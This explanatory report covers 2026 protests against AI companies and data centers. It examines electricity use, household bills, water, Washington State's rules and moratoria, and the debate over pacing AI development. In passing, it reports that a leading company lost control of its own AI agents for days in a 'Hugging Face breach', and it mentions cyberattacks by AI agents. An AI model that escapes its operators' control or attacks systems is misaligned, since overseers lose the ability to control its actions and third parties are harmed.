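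Seattle's moratorium on data centers is a more convincing case of public pressure working, because residents wrote to the council asking for the measure it then passed. The Bellevue protest had no published demand, so it had no comparable measure to win. The students at the sit-in did at least call on politicians to stop taking the industry's money, though they delivered this message to OpenAI rather than to the politicians.

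Most of the public already sided with the protesters on data centers. Another point or two of support would have helped them less than a few more council members willing to vote for a moratorium, and a local campaign can ask council members individually for their votes.

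## The protesters' complaints about data centers, energy and the AI race

According to GeekWire, the Bellevue protesters complained about data centers, energy use and an AI race that nobody controls. There is good evidence that data centers use a lot of electricity and will soon use much more. It is doubtful that they have raised household electricity bills across the country so far. Even people at the same AI company have given different accounts of whether AI progress is speeding up.

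### How much electricity data centers use

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count the servers and AI chips that companies have bought, estimate how much electricity each uses in a year, and add cooling and other overheads. The total covers every kind of data center, so it includes electricity used for email and company records as well as AI.

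Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 (9.5% to 15.3%). Most of the upper half of that range comes from uncertainty about how hard companies will run the chips that answer users' requests and how much power those chips draw while idle. About a year earlier, in early 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) used a broadly similar method and forecast about 430 terawatt-hours. The newer forecast is about 50% higher, though use at least doubles in both.

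Estimates of current use also differ. Canary Media reports nearly 313 terawatt-hours for 2025, and The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives a similar estimate, citing the IEA. One year's growth cannot explain the gap, because the 17% increase that The Deep Dive reports for 2025 would raise the Berkeley figure only to about 225 terawatt-hours. The sources probably count different things. For instance, the Berkeley figure excludes cryptocurrency mining.

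Data centers account for a larger share of the growth in US electricity demand than of total demand. They made up half of the growth in 2025, according to *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove 2026). Smith and colleagues put data centers' share of growth from 2024 to 2030 lower, at a third, because the forecasts they use also show demand rising steeply in the rest of the economy.

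A data center that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, as much as about 830,000 homes that each use 10,500 kilowatt-hours. Few sites with a 1-gigawatt grid connection would use that much, because developers usually ask for a bigger connection than they need, to allow for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, so such a site might use about as much electricity as 420,000 homes.

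The same adjustment applies to the five data centers that companies proposed in Seattle this spring. Their combined maximum demand was 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). CoStar's *Amazon’s hometown could become biggest city to ban data center development* puts that at about a third of the city's average use. Both comparisons assume that the sites would run at maximum demand all year. At the usual rate, they would have used closer to a sixth of what Seattle does. That is still a large addition for one city, and its utility would have to be ready to supply the maximum on the coldest evening of the year.

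### Who pays for new lines and power plants

In most states, a utility that builds a power line or power plant asks a state commission to let it recover the cost, plus an allowed return, through its rates. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, explains that the commission sets household rates across the utility's whole territory. A data center's neighbors therefore pay no more than people at the other end of the territory. The AI Now Institute calls this a problem because a town can refuse a data center and still share the cost of one next door.

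Households' share of the cost depends on how the commission divides it between types of customer. Data centers are usually on separate tariffs, which may include a charge based on their peak power use. Other customers face the most risk when a data center never opens or uses much less power than its developer promised, because they have to cover the cost of what the utility has already built for it.

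States have started to guard against this. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought long-term contracts or minimum bills, which a large customer must pay however little power it uses. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, uses the term "beneficiary-pays" for the general idea that whoever causes a cost should bear it. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge not to drive up electric bills, but a pledge is weaker than a tariff that a commission enforces.

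The most direct evidence so far on electric bills weighs against the protesters' complaint. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centers modestly lowered average household rates between 2015 and 2024, by about 0.4% for each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity.

Any such study is difficult because developers choose where to build. If they pick states where they expect power to stay cheap, a simple comparison will make data centers look harmless. Watten and colleagues addressed this problem by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to run along those highways, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway later attracted more data centers for reasons that had little to do with electricity prices.

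They attribute the result to a power system's high fixed costs. Poles, wires and plants cost about the same whether or not customers use them fully, so a large new customer can spread the cost over more kilowatt-hours. New generating equipment has also tended to be cheaper per unit than the equipment already on the system.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The paper calculates that data centers cut the average household customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but this applies its estimate for the whole decade. Its estimate for those later years alone is half as large, which implies a cut of about 3%. A simple comparison of changes within states, without the highway method, showed almost no effect. The highway method also assumes that, after allowing for population and economic output, the old highway plan affected electricity prices only through data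 centers. This is hard to be sure of, because highways shaped where people and factories went. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities. It seems safer to conclude that data centers did not raise household rates much on average than that they reduced them.

Other reviews reach similarly cautious conclusions. The New Jersey State Policy Lab calls the evidence "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a white paper by the consulting firm E3, finds the link between growing demand and rates complex. The Columbia review lists storm recovery, grid repairs and fuel prices among the causes of recent increases. NetChoice, a technology trade group, points to California, where rates rose sharply because of wildfire costs even though the state added relatively few data centers.

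None of this settles what will happen next, because the study's data end in 2024, before most of the expected growth, and its argument depends on utilities being able to build. Gas turbines and transformers are now in short supply, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has held up approvals for wind and solar projects. Watten and colleagues say such limits could reverse their result. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States (2026)* finds that local power capacity grows about three years after a county's first data centers arrive, so supply could tighten in the meantime. Supply has already tightened at PJM, the grid operator for a large area from New Jersey to Illinois, and data centers were among several causes of a rise in what it pays power plants to be available.

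People's Action was therefore generalizing too broadly about the country when it complained in August that families were already paying for data centers through higher bills. But the complaint was a reasonable warning about places where demand is growing faster than supply.

### Water, air and noise

The grid spreads a data center's electricity costs over a region, but its noise and most of its effect on water are local. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Farms use far more water than data centers do, both nationally and in Washington State, but a data center can still strain the supply of a town that relies on one aquifer or an overcommitted river. It needs the most cooling in hot weather, when farms and households also want more water.

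Front and Centered, a Washington environmental justice group, surveyed 30 communities it considers the most affected by data centers in the state. It concluded that they had no energy or water to spare, according to KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026), which also notes the drought and the competing claims on the state's water. Liz Emmens of Tri-Cities Data Center Watch told the station about low-frequency noise that goes on day and night. These are advocates' accounts from places chosen because they are badly affected, so they show what can go wrong at a data center but are weak evidence about the typical one.

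Companies can reduce water use with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water but often takes more electricity. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has recommended making such systems mandatory, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026).

Air pollution is also becoming more local. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites research finding that a third of planned data centers would have their own power supply, mostly from gas. Burning gas on site exposes neighbors to exhaust that a power plant elsewhere would otherwise have emitted.

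For the climate groups in Bellevue, the national total matters most, because carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Berkeley's central forecast implies that annual demand will rise by about 457 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If gas supplied all of the increase, emissions would rise by about 180 million metric tons a year, or nearly 4% of current US energy emissions. Wind, solar and nuclear power will supply some of it, so the real figure should be lower. The added emissions would still matter in a country trying to cut its total, but they would be far too small to make data centers the main cause of climate change.

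### Washington State's power and tax breaks

Washington produces more hydropower than any other state, and dams generate more than half of its electricity. Cheap power from the Columbia River drew Microsoft and other companies to Quincy, a farming town in the middle of the state. GeekWire (2026) reports that Microsoft has about 30 data centers in Washington, while Amazon has built mostly across the border in Oregon. Emmens puts the total for all owners in Washington at more than 100.

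Hydropower makes these data centers nominally cleaner than ones that run on gas. But the dams already have customers and produce less power in dry years, and nobody is likely to build another large one on the Columbia. A new data center in Washington must therefore either take hydropower that someone else would have used or rely on new wind, solar, gas or imported power. Washington's *House Bill 2515* (2026) calls data centers the largest source of expected growth in electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest. They could use more than a fifth of Oregon's power by 2030, according to an EPRI forecast reported by E&E News.

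The industry's case is strongest in rural towns. A report that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, commissioned from PwC credits data centers with nearly 9,000 jobs in Washington in 2023, another 39,000 indirect jobs, and $1.8 billion in state and local taxes. The indirect jobs are an estimate of how many jobs the industry's spending supports elsewhere, and such estimates tend to favor whoever pays for them. But even House Bill 2515, a bill to regulate the industry, says that data centers have brought construction jobs and significant tax revenue, especially to rural communities. Labor unions and some local governments testified against the bill. Mary Dye, a Republican legislator, told the San Juan Journal that data centers "pay their fair share" for the grid, and spoke of a "Quincy miracle".

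The state has also given up tax revenue to attract data centers. It began exempting data centers in rural counties from sales tax on equipment in 2010 and extended the exemption to the Seattle area in 2022. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that data centers in the three Seattle-area counties saved $42.4 million over three years. In March 2026 the legislature ended the exemption for replacing equipment in existing data centers, effective 1 July. This exemption was valuable because companies replace the equipment every three to five years. The state's revenue department expects the change to raise $143.9 million in the two-year budget period that starts in 2027. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition called it a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy".

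Between 38 and 40 states offer similar exemptions, so Diorio may be right that Washington will lose some projects by acting alone. The number of states offering them also suggests that states are bidding against one another for data centers that companies would build somewhere anyway.

The cost of the tax breaks is unclear. Front and Centered found that data centers reported almost $200 million in tax breaks in 2025. Governor Bob Ferguson says that ending the last major exemption would bring in $25 million a year. Adding the revenue department's estimate of roughly $72 million a year for the exemption that ended in July brings the total to only about half of what Front and Centered found. Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, asked the governor's office a similar question and got no answer.

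### Rules and moratoria in Washington

House Bill 2515 would have applied to data centers using more than 20 megawatts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). They would have had to pay extra utility charges, meet clean energy requirements and shut off power when demand on the grid peaked, according to Washington State Standard's *It's lights out for Washington legislature's effort to regulate data centers* (2026). They would also have had to disclose their energy and water use. The House passed the bill, but Microsoft opposed it in the Senate, calling it "uniquely anti-competitive", and it died there in early March. Amazon did not testify but also lobbied for changes.

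Cities and counties then acted faster than the state. On 9 June, Seattle passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts), which the council can extend by six months. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reports that the moratorium exempts about 30 smaller data centers already in the city and lets each expand by another 20 megavolt-amperes. City staff are supposed to have permanent zoning rules ready by early 2027.

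*Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion article, called the measure symbolic politics with real costs. It quoted Debora Juarez, a council member who said she would stop AI and data center development entirely if she could. In the council's announcement, Juarez said that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers", which is a fair description of its legal effect. Still, it is hard to call the moratorium merely symbolic, given the five proposals for 369 megawatts. Two of the four companies had dropped theirs before the vote, but without a pause, the city would have had to judge the remaining proposals before it had any rules for them.

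The charge fits Skagit County, north of Seattle, better. In July, the county adopted a six-month pause on data centers in its unincorporated areas to protect farmland, although no one had formally proposed one there, according to KIRO 7's *Skagit County hits pause on building data centers to protect farmlands* (2026). Spokane, in eastern Washington, had begun a one-year halt in June on accepting and processing building permits for new data centers, according to KXLY's *Spokane City Council implements moratorium on new data center building permits* (2026).

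On 30 November Ferguson announced that he would try again at the state level. Under his plan, developers would pay for the power they use without raising other customers' rates, meet stricter water standards and help the state reach its clean energy goals. Public agencies could no longer sign secrecy agreements about data centers, which Washington AI Resistance had asked for in June. The legislature would have to approve the plan in 2027. Beth Doglio, who sponsored House Bill 2515, is again one of the sponsors.

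The plan does not include a moratorium. *More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations want a complete pause on data center development, and that Front and Centered has proposed a three-year one. A pause would stop developers from getting projects approved before the new rules take effect, but it could also lead them to build in Oregon instead. The AI Now Institute cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved over the state line to Mississippi, where it affected many of the same people, and concludes that the moratorium should be national. If Washington made data centers pay their full costs, most of the argument about bills would disappear, but a rule about rates would not relieve a town's water shortage.

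### Whether OpenAI's office was a fitting target

The Bellevue office appears to house only staff, and GeekWire's description of it mentions no data center. It may have an ordinary server room, but an office tower would be an unusual place to train AI models.

OpenAI's best-known computing site is in Abilene, Texas, and is part of Stargate, its data center program. Crusoe, an AI company that also has an office in Bellevue, developed the site. In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners Oracle and SoftBank announced more Stargate sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere in the Midwest. OpenAI also rents computing power from Microsoft and Amazon. There is no complete public list of the buildings that run its models, so some of its work may happen in Quincy.

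Microsoft would have been a better target for a protest about electricity in Washington State. Its headquarters are in the next city, it owns many of the state's data centers, and it publicly opposed the bill to regulate them. GeekWire's account of the bill's defeat does not mention OpenAI. The protesters could correctly reply that companies are building so many data centers because of demand for AI, and that OpenAI has done more than almost anyone to create that demand. But that makes the office a symbol of the problem, and nobody inside could have changed the terms on which a Washington utility sells power.

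The office makes more sense as a target for a complaint about the AI race. Engineers and researchers work there, and events two weeks before the protest had shown that employees have some influence over their companies.

### Whether the AI race is out of control

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate halt. Their request implies that they thought nobody could yet slow development reliably. The signatories are not a random sample of their colleagues, but they know the work, and many stand to gain financially from faster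 development.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after the Bellevue protest. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what a law might require: risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to give people time to examine it. Amodei opposes a general pause, so he is proposing much less than Pause AI wants. Some members of Congress would go further than either and ban superintelligent AI.

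The case for urgency rests largely on the idea that AI is speeding up its own development. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). However, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

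The two accounts could both be true. If the research is getting harder, AI could be contributing more even though the index rises steadily, because the company would have slowed down without it. The newest models may also have changed the pace of research since October. Still, the report gave measurements, while the interview gave an executive's judgment at a time when investors like to hear that a company's AI is improving itself. The public evidence clearly shows that AI is doing more of the work of AI research, but it is uncertain whether this has sped up progress at Google DeepMind.

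Opponents of a slowdown make several arguments. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that big companies will write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. That is a serious concern when the heads of the leading companies agree on a regulation, but it does not explain why more than a thousand employees asked for something similar. A second objection is that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones that did not wait. A delay of two or three months would matter a great deal only if the American lead were short, which is presumably why the letter called for an international effort. Slowing down would also delay any good the next models might do, in medicine for example, and that harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the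 patients who would have been helped sooner.

The protesters' phrase "beyond anyone's control" is partly right. In the Hugging Face breach, a leading company had lost control of its own agents for days, and the companies' leaders now say they want the government to help set the pace. But Amodei mostly proposes ordinary regulation of the kind governments already apply to drugs and aircraft. The race also depends on data centers, which councils and legislatures can control because the buildings need permits and electricity. Google DeepMind credited its above-trend model partly to more computing power, and companies get much of that power by building data centers.

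## AI protests and politics from late August to December 2026

In the fall of 2026, two of the groups that had organized the Bellevue protest shifted their attention from OpenAI to the people who decide whether Washington State gets more data centers. No later protest at OpenAI's Bellevue office seems to have made the news.

### The Seattle area

Washington AI Resistance and its allies held a statewide day of action on Sunday 4 October. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) reports that they had planned more than 20 events, including four in Seattle and others in Tacoma, Olympia, Spokane and Moses Lake, which is in the same county as Quincy's data centers. The organizers wanted the state to pause construction of new data centers until it had rules on the costs to residents, communities and the environment. Unlike the Bellevue protest, the day of action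 had a demand that the legislature could grant. The campaign still used heated language, including the call that Common Dreams quoted in its title, *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026).

In Seattle, activists were also preparing for the end of the city's one-year moratorium. 350 Seattle's *data center resistance* invites volunteers to join a team that wants to influence the permanent rules, including the electric rates for large data centers. Troublemakers is one of its partners. This work will probably get less coverage than the pink vests did, but it targets specific rules that the city has to decide on.

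Bishop reports that on Monday 26 October, members of Troublemakers interrupted the opening panel of Seattle AI Week several times, objecting to the push to build more data centers. Former governor Chris Gregoire, several business leaders and a policy adviser to Governor Bob Ferguson argued at the event that Washington needed to do more to stay competitive in AI.

The protesters had chosen a better audience than in August, because a governor's adviser might be able to change the state's data center policy. The headline also mentioned their complaint, contrasting "AI optimism" with "data center backlash". GeekWire's headline about the Bellevue protest had mentioned balloons and hot pink vests.

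Local leaders were already worried about competitiveness. On 14 September, leaders from four counties launched the Partnership for a Competitive Puget Sound, with a 20-point plan. *'The warning signs are flashing'* (Bishop, 2026) describes the plan as a response to the loss of nearly 7,000 jobs the year before. The group also complained that the Seattle area's technology industry had no coordinated strategy. The loss was about a third of one percent of the region's more than two million jobs, but it was unwelcome in a place used to fast growth.

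The two sides at AI Week were only partly in conflict. Most of the well-paid AI jobs near Seattle are in offices like OpenAI's, while many of the state's data centers are east of the Cascade Mountains and employ few people once built. Washington could therefore welcome the offices and restrict the data centers. But some companies might see the restrictions as hostile, and rural counties would lose tax revenue.

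Ferguson's data center plan, announced five weeks after the panel, included stricter rules but not the pause that protesters had demanded on 4 October. The plan largely revives a bill that failed in the legislature in March, so its main ideas predate both the Bellevue protest and the disruption of AI Week, though the protests may have encouraged him to act.

### Protests at AI companies and events elsewhere

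On Wednesday 2 September, hundreds of people protested outside a hotel in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where technology executives were attending an event of the G20, a group of major economies. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were angry about AI, data centers and the billionaires behind them, among other things. The article names no organizer or single demand. One student complained that data centers were polluting water and air. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the university there, said that the hundreds of jobs developers promised would last only for the few years of construction.

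Inside, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that AI would need much more infrastructure even if it became far more efficient. Without that infrastructure, he said, AI would be expensive to use. This was less than three weeks after the Bellevue protest, so OpenAI's public position on data centers had not softened.

The executives' answer to Timblin was reasonable, since building data centers supports construction work and equipment makers, and the centers' owners can go on paying local taxes long after the builders leave. Loudoun County, Virginia, has lowered its residential property tax rate every year for a decade, but it has the world's highest concentration of data centers. A county that has only one, or that gave up much of the tax to attract it, should expect a much smaller benefit. And if house prices are rising, a lower tax rate may not reduce homeowners'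 bills.

Not everyone outside the hotel opposed AI. John Montavon, a former teacher, said that people could use it for good or ill, but he questioned whether the executives inside should decide how it develops, an objection that cleaner data centers would not address.

Two weeks later, on Thursday 17 September, about two dozen people held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a large San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes them as expressing disapproval of AI in general.

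About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco on Tuesday 20 October for a walkout called "Freeze AI". It was part of a national protest across 50 cities and college campuses, organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a pause in AI development while the public and Congress decided on rules for developing and using it.

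These San Francisco crowds were much smaller than the hundreds who had marched between the AI companies' offices in July. That march was on a Saturday, and the two fall rallies were on working days, which may explain some of the difference. If all 50 "Freeze AI" rallies had drawn two dozen people each, the national total would have been about 1,200, similar to the organizers' count for Dump Big Tech. The real total could easily have been higher or lower, because this estimate is based on only one rally.

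Anthropic became a target in November because it was about to hold its initial public offering (IPO). On Monday 9 November, about a dozen people from Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit entered the lobby of its New York office with a banner reading "Block the IPO". Another dozen or two protested outside. About two dozen police officers arrived after 15 minutes and told people to leave. Five protesters stayed, knowing the police would arrest them. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) is the main account, by a photographer whose pictures support the description of a small protest.

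A few people, whom Pak took to be Anthropic employees, pushed past the protesters angrily. Others smiled and took pictures. The protest had little chance of stopping the sale. Securities regulators check whether a company has told investors what they need to know, not whether its business is good for the world, and Anthropic was unlikely to cancel the sale because of a sit-in.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. AI researchers and community members protested at the company's San Francisco headquarters that day, according to *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). The television station that published the report labeled its picture as showing arrested protesters.

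Some of the people who protested outside OpenAI in March admired Anthropic, but by November that reputation did little to protect it from protests. The differences between the two companies matter less to groups that object to AI billionaires or to the speed of AI development.

### Whether the movements were merging

The "Freeze AI" rallies are the best evidence of different movements joining forces. Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. One speaker at the San Francisco rally was Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, a group whose name was also a slogan at the safety movement's July march. Protesters nearby held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" and "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

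They also had a demand that could serve all of them, a freeze on AI development. It was a more useful shared goal than any QuitGPT and Pause AI had had before. A freeze would give the safety movement most of what it has asked for since 2023, and it would probably also reduce demand for new data centers and slow the replacement of workers.

The groups still had different ideas of success, so they could disagree about when to end a freeze. Irreplaceable wants Congress to set rules first, but a union might be satisfied with protection for jobs. The groups can postpone this argument while they are losing, but they would have to decide what to accept if Congress began to write a law.

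Elsewhere, the groups mostly seem to have shared targets. The New York occupation and the protest in San Francisco ten days later were both about Anthropic's sale of shares, but there is no evidence that the same people planned them. The three New York groups focused their protest on billionaires. The AI researchers in San Francisco probably came for other reasons, since people in their field have more often protested about safety. The safety movement also kept holding its own events, such as the November rally in Boston.

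Organized labor was divided. National union leaders helped found Irreplaceable, but unions in Washington State had testified against the bill to regulate data centers. Unions have different interests in AI, since some represent people who build data centers and others represent people who fear that AI will take their jobs.

The anti-war movement was prominent in earlier protests at OpenAI but was the least visible movement in these later ones. The organizers' main demands in the fall were a freeze, a moratorium on data centers and an end to Anthropic's share sale. None of these would stop the Pentagon from using existing models.

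### Republicans and data centers

Most Republican politicians had come to speak negatively about data centers, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy* (Cooper, 2026), an opinion article of 31 August. In Texas, which has the second-most data centers of any state, Governor Greg Abbott introduced stricter rules during a close race for reelection. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, took a harder line while running for the Senate.

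Cooper thinks public opinion forced the change, and he cites polling on data centers. In a survey by Heatmap News, an energy and climate publication, support for data centers fell from 43% to 15% in a year, while opposition rose from 42% to 75%. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats were opposed. An Economist/YouGov poll in early September found that two-thirds of Americans were against a data center in their own area. The level of opposition depends on the question, as it did for Gallup and Annenberg, but all of these polls show clear majorities against data centers.

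The party's critics gave a similar explanation and doubted that Republicans were sincere. One critic, quoted in Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* (2026), said that Republicans were "realizing how wildly unpopular Big AI's agenda is". Cooper accused them of trying to make voters forget their record. In May 2025, almost every House Republican voted for a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have banned state and local regulation of AI models and data centers for ten years.

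That vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for data centers than Cooper suggests. The ban was one provision in an enormous bill that the president badly wanted, so a Republican who disliked the ban would have had to oppose the whole bill. When senators voted on the ban separately in July 2025, they removed it by 99 votes to 1. The public was then about evenly divided on data centers, going by the earlier Heatmap figures, so the senators must have had reasons other than public opposition. Some Republicans were wary of the industry's wishes well before data centers became so unpopular.

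These accounts link the shift of August 2026 to public opinion and the coming elections, not to a particular protest. If any demonstrations influenced Republican politicians, the conservative ones of 18 July are much more likely to have done so than Dump Big Tech. The July protests took place in 42 states, a month before the shift became national news, and their leader came from the politicians' own side. Republican candidates also encountered the issue in person on 27 July, when people waiting for Trump at an event in Milford, Michigan, carried signs against data centers. The Bellevue protest came only six days before Common Dreams reported the shift, and its organizers had little influence with Republicans.

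The politicians risked very little by changing how they talked, and companies kept building. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the Associated Press, reports that the United States had about 4,000 data centers in September, with more than 3,000 others planned or under construction. Cooper counts dozens of cancellations. Even 100 cancellations would be about 3% of the data centers planned or under construction, though this leaves out those that companies never proposed because they expected a fight.

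The companies' leaders were still worried. In August, Dario Amodei of Anthropic admitted that AI faced a crisis of public trust and said that regaining it would take a breakthrough such as curing cancer. He and Altman had also softened their earlier warnings about mass job losses. Those warnings had helped make AI unpopular, so both men had a commercial reason to soften them whether or not their forecasts had changed.

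### The midterm elections

By October AI was an issue even in neighborhood politics. In *The AI Wars Come to Ravenna*, an election story about a part of Seattle, Cheadle (2026) thought that people would probably remember 2026 as the year AI became a mainstream political issue. He cited the protests against data centers, the cyberattacks by AI agents, and the sudden fame of Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and issued a public warning. The first two were also subjects of the Bellevue protest. Cheadle was judging how much attention AI was getting, and an issue can get a lot of attention without changing many votes.

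Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. It is hard to say how much AI contributed, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were unhappy about many other things. Many candidates in both parties had moved toward the public's position on data centers, which made it harder for voters to choose between them on the issue. Paxton took a harder line but still lost the Texas Senate race to the Democrat James Talarico. His defeat does not show that voters disbelieved him about data centers, since they could have rejected him for many other reasons.

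The industry's money did not guarantee success either, as South Carolina's Senate race showed. Researchers would need to ask voters what changed their minds to learn whether AI decided that race or any other.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. Investors also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off.

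The election changed less in Washington State than some local commentary suggested. Democrats already controlled both houses of the legislature and the governor's office in March, when the bill to regulate data centers died in the state senate. City Cast Seattle's podcast episode *What the Election Means for Data Centers* (2026) introduces the subject by saying that Democrats now control all three, which "could spell doom for data centers". The bill's prospects in 2027 depend less on that control than on whether Ferguson can win over enough members of his own party.

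### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most far-reaching proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

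The list of precursors is the most disputed part of the bill. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use. Supporters of a ban have a good reason to include precursors, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. But nobody knows which abilities come shortly before superintelligence, so a cautious list will tend to include abilities that current models have, and a short list may miss the real precursors.

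In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Legislators would not have to define superintelligence, but they would have to decide how much of the development work people must still do. That would also be difficult, because AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

Protests are one of several possible influences on the bill. Sanders was already sponsoring a national pause on data centers before Dump Big Tech began, so the August actions cannot explain his interest in restricting the industry. The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter in July also gave legislators reasons to act. The "Freeze AI" rallies took place after Sanders and Casar had introduced the bill, so they may have helped build support for it but cannot have prompted it.

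In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). The bill had not become law. The new Democratic majorities will make it easier to get a hearing, but passing the bill would be much harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto this one. His adviser David Sacks had already dismissed even Amodei's milder plan.
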